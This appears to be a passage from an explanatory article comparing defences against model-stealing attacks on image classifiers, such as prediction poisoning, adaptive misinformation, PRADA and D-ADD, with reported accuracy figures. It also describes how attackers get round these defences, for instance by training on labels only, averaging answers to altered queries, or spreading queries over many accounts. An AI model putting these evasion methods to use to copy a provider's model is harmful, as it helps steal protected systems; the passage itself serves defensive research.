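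MAD greatly reduced the accuracy of copies trained on its probabilities. On MNIST, the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target lost less than one percentage point. For JB-top3, the targeted Jacobian-based attack, the copy's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 35.7%. On the bird classifier, the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the target lost about two percentage points.

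The calculation also slows responses, because it needs one backward pass through the stand-in network for each class. The average response time rose from 0.9 to 6.5 milliseconds on MNIST and from 5 to 816 milliseconds on Caltech256, which has 256 classes.

### Why keeping the top class limits a defence

If a defence never changes the top class, the attacker can discard the altered probabilities and keep only the label, which is the same one an undefended label-only service would return. Any label-only attack therefore uses the same queries and produces the same copy as it would without the defence. At best, such a defence reduces a soft-label attacker to label-only performance.

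How much protection this gives depends on the task. When Orekondy and colleagues trained Knockoff Nets copies on labels instead of probabilities from undefended targets, the copies' accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 23.4 points on bird images. Those drops are the most that a defence of this kind could have caused in those experiments.

Orekondy and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers protected by reverse sigmoid or MAD-argmax. Both defences lowered the accuracy of copies trained on probabilities, but an attacker who used only the labels recovered up to the full original performance. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, also found that reverse sigmoid gave only marginal protection once the attacker switched to labels.

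An attacker may do better than this by recovering some of the true probabilities. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a smoothing attack, which sends several altered versions of each image and averages the answers to suppress the defence's changes. *QUEEN* (2024) proposes another defence and treats attackers who estimate the clean probabilities from the altered ones as the greatest threat to it. However, Lee and colleagues tried to reverse their own noise and got no better results than with labels.

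An owner who returns only labels therefore gets at least as much protection as one who alters the probabilities but keeps the top class. Altered probabilities are worth sending only if customers can still use them. If the owner gives customers a way to correct them, an attacker can sign up as a customer and do the same.

### Changing some of the labels

The ordinary version of MAD can change the top class, so an attacker can't fully undo it by discarding the probabilities and keeping only the labels. On CIFAR-10, using the labels was still the attacker's best option, but the copy was 9 percentage points less accurate than one made from an undefended target. Orekondy and colleagues also tried other network designs and training methods, and repeated queries with cropped or flipped images, but none worked better than using the labels.

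The formula helps explain why MAD can mislead an attacker without giving honest users many wrong labels. The photograph of a bridge has probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for cat, dog and fox. If the defence moves the answer toward "fox", the label changes once ε reaches about 0.2. For a clear photograph of a cat with a probability of 0.99, the label changes only when ε is almost 1. On CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues considered limits between 0.95 and 0.99 reasonable. Most changed labels should therefore be for images that the target classifies with low confidence, which are common among an attacker's unrelated photographs.

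Adaptive misinformation, the defence of Kariyappa and Qureshi, uses this difference in confidence deliberately. If yₘₐₓ is the target's highest probability, the service returns

y′ = (1 − α) × (target's answer) + α × (misleading answer)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(1000 × (yₘₐₓ − τ)))

The factor of 1,000 makes α work almost like a switch at the threshold τ. If τ is 0.7, a photograph with a top probability of 0.90 gets the target's answer, and one with 0.40 gets the misleading answer. A second network, trained to give the correct class a low probability, supplies the misleading answers. The owner also trains the target to give low top probabilities on a collection of unrelated images, which makes the two kinds of query easier to separate.

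Kariyappa and Qureshi found that the target assigned lower confidence to queries from both Knockoff Nets and Jacobian-based augmentation than to ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. They report that their defence, adaptive misinformation, lowers a copy's accuracy by up to 40% and the target's by less than 0.5%. On a classifier for 17 kinds of flower, it held the Knockoff Nets copy to 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for prediction poisoning. But both defences lowered the target's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%.

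The defence also gives wrong answers to the honest users who most need to know that the classifier is unsure. Someone who sends a blurred photograph of a flower, for example, may receive a deliberately wrong species name. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest making the misleading answers look as confident as the true ones so that attackers can't filter them out, but then customers couldn't either.

Training on labels instead of the returned probabilities made the Knockoff Nets copies worse. But with Jacobian-based augmentation, it gave a better copy at some settings of the defence, and adaptive misinformation then defended about as well as prediction poisoning or slightly better.

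### The defences at equal cost

Khaled and colleagues compared several defences under the same two limits. Each could add at most 0.9 to the distance between true and altered probabilities and at most one percentage point to the target's error. Their own defence, Deception, combines reverse sigmoid's noise with a confidence threshold like the one in adaptive misinformation. The attacker used Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries and trained on the returned probabilities. The table gives the copy's accuracy in per cent:

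| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Traffic signs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 43.1 | 69.1 | 92.8 | 38.9 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 80.8 | 35.8 | 48.9 | 85.8 | 16.2 |
| Prediction poisoning (MAD) | 78.5 | 39.7 | 59.6 | 85.2 | 22.9 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 80.1 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 88.0 | 11.1 |
| Deception | 78.1 | 29.7 | 40.3 | 78.3 | 14.4 |

No defence lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy by more than 4 points. The attacker queried that target with CIFAR-100 photographs, which come from the same source as the target's training images, so the target probably answered many of them confidently. In *HODA*, returning only labels lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy made with CIFAR-100 photographs by 13 points. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that an attacker can make a more accurate copy from altered probabilities than from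 labels alone.

Deception gave the best protection on four of the five tasks and added almost nothing to the response time. But Khaled and colleagues tested it only against attacks that use probabilities. Its results barely changed when they allowed the target up to five points of extra error, which suggests that it rarely changes the top class. If so, an attacker who uses only the labels would avoid most of the defence's effect.

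### Detecting suspicious queries

An owner can also inspect the queries instead of changing every answer. This works the same way whether the service returns labels or probabilities. PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, compares each new image with earlier ones from the same customer that the target put in the same class, and records the distance to the closest. For ordinary queries, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but Jacobian-based attacks alter old images by a fixed step, so many of their distances are nearly identical.

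Once a customer has 100 recorded distances, PRADA removes outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score near 1 when the distances follow a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm if the score falls below a chosen threshold. On MNIST, it detected the original Jacobian-based attack after 120 queries, only 20 of which were altered images, and raised no false alarms.

The threshold is harder to set for traffic signs. With a threshold that gave no false alarms, PRADA missed the attack that steers its queries toward random classes, because the attack's large steps happened to produce natural-looking distances between queries. A stricter threshold caught the attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms when an honest customer sent successive photographs of the same sign, as a moving car would.

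PRADA depends on the attacker making new queries out of old ones, and it largely misses attacks that use natural photographs. Mei and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that an attacker queried with CIFAR-100 photographs. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of honest queries, PRADA also accepted 95.5% of the attacker's.

An attacker who does alter images can hide the pattern with extra queries. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten times as many additional queries as the attack itself. The attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts, because PRADA examines each account separately.

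### Random labels for suspicious accounts

D-ADD, the defence of Mei and colleagues, compares the content of a customer's images with the target's training data. For each class, the owner stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features that the target calculates from its training images. The service keeps the features of each account's last 16 or 32 images and groups them by predicted class. It then calculates the distance for each class c:

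d꜀ = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

where μ′ and Σ′ describe the account's images and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If cats in the training data have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the account's "cats" have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10.

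The account's score is the average distance, weighted by the number of images in each class. If 12 of 16 images are "cats" at a distance of 10 and 4 are "dogs" at a distance of 2, the score is 8. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the service returns a random answer. D-ADD first moves each image's features toward the averages of the classes it resembles, to allow for honest customers with different cameras or backgrounds.

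A random answer contains no trace of the true one, so switching to labels doesn't help the attacker. The table gives the copy's accuracy in per cent against Knockoff Nets with probabilities and against DFMS, the attack with synthetic images, with labels:

| Target | Knockoff Nets, undefended | Knockoff Nets, D-ADD | DFMS with labels, undefended | DFMS with labels, D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2 | 10.2 | 98.0 | 12.7 |
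| CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 12.4 | 89.0 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.3 | 3.2 | 68.7 | 2.9 |

All the defended copies performed close to chance. The same tests included MeCo, which defends against synthetic queries by randomising the target's input. On MNIST, MeCo lowered the accuracy of a DFME copy trained on probabilities from 98.9% to 80.0%, but a DFMS copy trained on labels still reached 98.4%.

D-ADD lowered the targets' accuracy on their own test images by at most 0.37 percentage points. The loss may be larger for customers whose images come from elsewhere. Mei and colleagues set the detector to accept 95% of honest queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier. It let through 0.03% of attack queries when the honest customers sent CIFAR-10 test images, but 5.7% when they sent similar photographs from STL-10. In both cases, 5% of honest queries would get a random answer.

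D-ADD also assumes that the attacker has few images from the target's task. Mei and colleagues gave one attacker 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to mix with unrelated photographs. This attacker's copy reached 27.5% accuracy against D-ADD and 89.4% against an undefended target. But a copy trained only on the answers for the 5,000 task images reached 70.5%, and an attacker who sent only those images would probably look like an honest customer. *MISLEADER* (2025) proposes a defence that doesn't assume attackers send unrelated images. It replaces the target with an ensemble of different models distilled from it and trains them to stay accurate for users while making their answers harder to learn from.

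Attackers can also split their queries among accounts so that none sends enough to raise its score. D-ADD fills each new account's window with training images to protect honest new users, but this also gives an attacker's new accounts low starting scores. Mei and colleagues estimate that evading the defence would take thousands of accounts, and note that providers often limit how many one person can open.
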